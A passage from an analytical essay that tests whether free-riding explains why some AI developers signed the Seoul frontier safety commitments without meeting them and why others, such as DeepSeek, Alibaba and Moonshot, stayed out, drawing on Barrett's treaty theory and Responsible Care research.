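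The weak terms could still be a result of free-riding, because Barrett would expect negotiators to weaken an agreement when they can't enforce a stronger one. Showing this would require evidence that the governments proposed stricter rules and dropped them so that companies would sign. No published account of the drafting records such a bargain.

### The strongest outsiders arrived late

Timing explains some of the absences. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not yet prominent open-weight developers when the governments drew up their list, so their absence can be explained without free-riding.

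This explanation does not fit Alibaba, which was already well established, or DeepSeek and Moonshot once they had become leaders. Timing explains how the gap began, but something else must have made it last, perhaps politics, indifference or the lack of an invitation.

### Signing and doing nothing was cheaper

A free-riding company would have done better to sign the pledge, enjoy the publicity and ignore the duties than to stay out. Six signatories had published no safety framework ten months after the deadline, and none of them faced a formal penalty.

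Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British government the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit. The government did not require companies to provide this access before including them in the Seoul announcement a month later.

King and Lenox describe the same danger in Responsible Care. A company can adopt a standard on paper and use its membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it hard to tell serious members from the rest. In the ten-developer example, a company that signs and releases its model anyway gets the same 90 as a company that never signed, plus any good publicity from signing.

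The free-rider explanation can't by itself explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. If they had mainly wanted to avoid limits on what they could do, they did not need to stay out. Signing does carry some risk of public criticism, but Mistral's experience suggests that the risk was small.

If there were any free-riders, they are easier to find among the signatories than among the companies that did not sign. Mistral shared the credit for an international agreement while other companies wrote frameworks and tested against them. But Mistral gained reputation from the other signatories rather than safety, because hardly any company had made the world safer by withholding weights against its own interest.

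### Some companies think open release is good

The free-rider explanation also applies only if everyone agrees that restraint is valuable but wants someone else to provide it. Many open-weight developers do not agree, as Zuckerberg's essay and Microsoft's open letter show. If they are right about a particular model, publishing it provides a public benefit, and a company that withholds it contributes too little.

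Barrett makes a similar distinction for countries. Some damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it, and he argues that trade sanctions should apply only to free-riders, not to every country outside a treaty. Likewise, a developer that sincerely sees no danger in its model is not taking advantage of others' caution, though its release may do just as much harm. Better evidence about the danger might change its behaviour, as might threats and rewards.

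It is hard to judge whether developers sincerely believe in releasing weights when they also profit from it. Moonshot was short of computing power, so it had good reason to publish its weights whatever it thought about safety. There is also less disagreement about the most dangerous models, since even Meta accepts in its framework that some models could be too dangerous to release.

Weak terms and easy non-compliance explain more of the signatories' behaviour than free-riding does. Among the outsiders, late arrival partly explains why they did not sign at first, and a favourable view of open release may explain why some of them saw no reason to sign later. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations from inside DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which have not publicly explained why they did not sign.

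The free-rider theory fits better when keeping a promise could have hurt the developer. Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors did not. Keeping that promise might have lost it its place at the frontier, and it dropped the promise partly because of competitors. Barrett would expect a member to behave this way when a deep commitment binds it alone. But Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, had both signed at Seoul.
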